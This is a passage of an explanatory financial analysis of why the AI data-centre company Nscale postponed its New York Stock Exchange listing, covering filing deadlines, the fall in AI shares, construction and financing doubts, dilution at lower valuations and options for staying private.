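The regulator's staff check whether a prospectus gives investors the information they need, not whether the shares are worth buying. Nscale spent seven months on the confidential steps and filed publicly 24 days after signing a contract with Anthropic. Waiting for that contract may have delayed the filing, but it doubled the total contracted revenue that Nscale could show investors.

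Nscale (2026) announced its public filing on the day it filed. The company applied to trade on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. Rijo found that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley lead a group of 22 banks. Nscale Limited must become a public limited company, Nscale plc, before the sale closes.

A company that first files confidential drafts must generally make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts meeting investors. Nscale therefore could not have started those meetings before 3 October, which ruled out the September listing that PYMNTS had described in August. Once a company has chosen a price range, the remaining steps can take as little as two or three weeks, so a listing in late October or November was still possible.

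The September financing suggests that Nscale and Nvidia had such a date in mind. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia was to pay its last $1 billion around 16 November and receive either convertible notes or non-voting shares, "as applicable". The agreement presumably allowed for shares in case Nscale had listed by then.

The age of the accounts also limits when a company can list. For most companies going public, half-year accounts to 30 June become too old in about the second week of November. Nscale filed its amendment around that time, on 12 November, with only preliminary estimates for the third quarter. To list in December, it would probably have had to complete its third-quarter accounts and hold its investor meetings within a few weeks, before the market slowed for the holidays.

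A company can generally list using third-quarter accounts until the middle of February, after which the regulator expects audited accounts for the full year. A March listing would give Nscale time to include its 2026 results, while an earlier one could use its third-quarter accounts.

### From "on schedule" to March

In late October, Nscale's founder and chief executive, Josh Payne, reportedly told staff in a memo that the listing was on schedule and that the company was aiming for a $30 billion valuation. EconoTimes relayed this account on 29 October. The target was already $5 billion below the $35 billion the press had reported in September.

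Less than two weeks later, on 10 November, *The Telegraph* reported that Nscale's executives were considering whether to pause the listing until the next year. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Nscale filed its amendment on 12 November, with the price range and number of shares still blank. The filing does not contradict the report, because a company hoping to list within a few months has good reason to keep its prospectus up to date.

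The same month, Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, told staff by email that the company would stop hiring for the next few months, except for essential jobs, and cut unnecessary spending. 观点网's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026) attributed this to two unnamed people, one of whom said the hiring slowdown mainly affected office staff and did not apply to data-centre construction. Nscale had grown from about 300 employees at the start of 2026 to about 1,100.

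观点网 described the measures as preparation for the listing. That is reasonable, since a company that has almost quadrupled its staff in a year may want to show investors it can control costs. But Osofsky would have had little need to stop hiring for months if he had expected to list within weeks.

Nscale's filings show that it had not set a price by 12 November and that it needs more capital. Everything else about the delay, including the new date and the valuation that investors suggested, comes from leaked messages and unnamed people. US law restricts what a company may say publicly about its shares while it prepares to sell them, so outsiders can conclude little from the lack of an official explanation.

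### The fall in AI shares

Investors price a new listing partly by comparing it with similar companies that already trade. When shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fall, a fund can invest in an operating neocloud for less, so it will expect a lower price from Nscale too. Both companies' shares fell by more than a quarter in the month before 20 October. Eastmoney reported that they fell sharply again in November, and that in early December they were still well below their earlier highs.

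The decline went beyond neoclouds. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters linked the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. All three worries apply to Nscale, which needs to borrow heavily and plans its largest site in West Virginia.

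The timing fits this explanation. Payne's memo came before the fall on 5 November, and *The Telegraph*'s report came five days after the fall. The memo shows that managers had not yet told staff of a delay. It does not prove that Nscale was still confident in late October, because a chief executive has reasons to reassure staff even when a plan is in doubt.

The size of the valuation gap is harder to explain by the market alone. If Nscale's value had fallen in line with CoreWeave's and Nebius's shares up to 20 October, the September target of $35 billion would have dropped to about $25 billion. Reaching the middle of the range that investors suggested would have taken another fall of about 30%. The November sell-off may have been that large, or investors may have marked Nscale down for its own problems. They may also never have accepted the $35 billion target.

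Investors valued Nscale at $14.6 billion in its March funding round and have since agreed to put in $3.36 billion through convertible notes. Together these come to about $18 billion, which is within the suggested valuation range. If that range included the shares that the noteholders will receive, investors were offering almost nothing for the roughly $55 billion that Nscale had added to its total contract value (TCV) since early August. They apparently wanted Nscale to secure funding for the buildings before they would pay more for its contracts.

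### Doubts about Nscale and rival listings

Another reason for the delay, besides weaker investor confidence, was that Nscale had run into obstacles building data centres in Britain, Norway and elsewhere, according to 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026).

Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton in October was the most visible of these problems, and Wheatley wrote at the time that it could put the listing at risk. It probably did not cause the delay by itself. About ten days after the news, Payne reportedly told staff that the listing was on schedule, and Nscale's contract total did not fall. But the news would have made fund managers more likely to ask what happens if Monarch is late.

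The financing of Anthropic's building is a more serious doubt. It may have delayed both the listing and the loans, because investors and lenders would each prefer the other to commit first. Without the loans, investors in the listing might own part of a company that cannot deliver its largest contract. Lenders would want the new shareholders' money in place because it would take losses before theirs. Nscale could resolve this by persuading one large lender or investor to commit on the condition that the others follow.

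Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia two days after *The Telegraph* reported that a pause was being discussed, so his resignation cannot have started that discussion. It may have contributed to the decision to delay, because investors would have wanted to know whether Nvidia would keep investing in Nscale under a new chief executive before buying shares.

Rival listings could also have hurt Nscale, though Eastmoney's report of the delay does not mention them. Anthropic, an Nscale customer, published its own prospectus in October. If it sold 2% of its shares at its May valuation of $965 billion, it would raise about $19 billion, more than six times what Nscale hoped to raise. A fund that wanted to invest in AI might well choose Anthropic over Nscale. Firmus, another AI data-centre company, depends on Nvidia's investment as Nscale does, according to The Information. The two may therefore be competing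 for Nvidia's backing as well as for the same shareholders.

Price is the best-supported cause of the delay because it is the only one involving a reported disagreement. The fall in AI shares and doubts about Nscale both lowered the price investors would pay. If AI shares recover by March but investors still offer less than $20 billion, the doubts about Nscale will have mattered more than the market fall.

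### What listing at the lower price would have cost

Nscale could have listed in 2026 by accepting the investors' price, but its existing shareholders would then have given up much more of the company for the same money. The table assumes that Nscale sells $3 billion of new shares and that all $3.36 billion of notes convert at a 20% discount, as in the earlier example. The valuations do not include the new shares.

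| Valuation at listing | Existing shareholders keep | Noteholders receive | New buyers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| $30 billion | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| $17.5 billion | 71% | 17% | 12% |

At a valuation of $17.5 billion, the existing shareholders would give up 29% of the company, compared with 17% at $35 billion. The noteholders' discount protects them from a low price, so Payne, Aker and the other early shareholders would bear most of the loss.

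Waiting could also improve the figures in the prospectus. Nscale had about 25,000 chips running in August and took in about $167 million in the third quarter, or roughly $6,700 per chip. If the 50,000 chips running in mid-November each earn the same, quarterly revenue would be about $330 million, or $1.3 billion a year. A $30 billion valuation would then be about 22 times yearly sales, down from 45 times at the third-quarter rate. That multiple would still be higher than Nebius's in August, but easier to defend.

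### What the delay costs

Nscale will have to do without up to $3 billion for several more months. Borrowing $3 billion for six months at 10% a year would cost it about $150 million in interest.

The greater harm could be lost time at Monarch. Anthropic's service should start in late 2027, so money from a March listing would arrive about nine months before the building has to be ready, compared with about 14 months for a listing in October 2026. That could still be soon enough to help pay for the chips, but Nscale has to pay for generators, electrical equipment and construction earlier.

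Nscale could start with the $3.6 billion in cash it held at the end of September and Nvidia's last $1 billion. That money would cover more than half of the roughly $8 billion needed for the building's construction and power, if Nscale had no other sites to equip. If it spends the cash on Monarch and the listing slips again, it could be left with an unfinished building and no money for the chips.

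Employees and early investors would also wait longer to sell their shares. Rijo reported that directors, executives and nearly all other holders are expected to agree not to sell for 180 days after the listing. If Nscale lists in March, they will have to wait until September 2027, rather than the April they could have expected with an October 2026 listing. The delay could make it harder for Nscale to keep staff who accepted shares as part of their pay, particularly engineers whom other AI companies want to hire.

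### Could Nscale stay private?

Nscale does not have to list. Its statement in the November filing, "We will require additional capital", does not specify a source, and private investors have provided plenty so far. Nscale raised nearly $1.6 billion of new money in its Series C in March, and its September notes were to bring in $3.36 billion. The total, about $4.9 billion, is well above what it hoped to raise on the stock market.

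Nscale's private backers include suppliers, hedge funds and large trading firms, and it listed Citadel, Jane Street and Point72 among the investors in its March round. City AM described Nscale's $1.4 billion loan in February as part of a wider shift among AI infrastructure companies towards private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market). A company can borrow this way without publishing quarterly accounts, though it usually pays more interest than on publicly traded bonds.

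Nscale could therefore replace the $3 billion from the listing with private money, but it would find it much harder to replace the borrowing that the listing was supposed to make possible. It arranged about $11 billion privately in 2026, counting loans it had not yet drawn, and needs almost three times as much for Anthropic's building alone. Eastmoney's sources said a listing would give Nscale access to more kinds of debt.

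Another option is to sell part of the building to an infrastructure fund, which could provide half of the $6 billion of equity the project may need. That $3 billion would replace the listing, but the fund would get half of the profit from Anthropic's rent. Nscale has shared a site before, when it began its Norwegian project as a joint venture with Aker. It could also ask Anthropic to pay more in advance. Anthropic might agree if it needs the computing badly enough, but it would share the risk that Nscale never finishes the building.

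New private investors would probably not pay more. They can buy CoreWeave and Nebius shares instead, and they know what valuation other investors suggested for Nscale. They would also want compensation for holding shares that are hard to sell. The investors who bought notes in September expected to exchange them for listed shares at a discount. If Nscale stayed private for several years, it would have to repay them or agree on another way to convert the notes.
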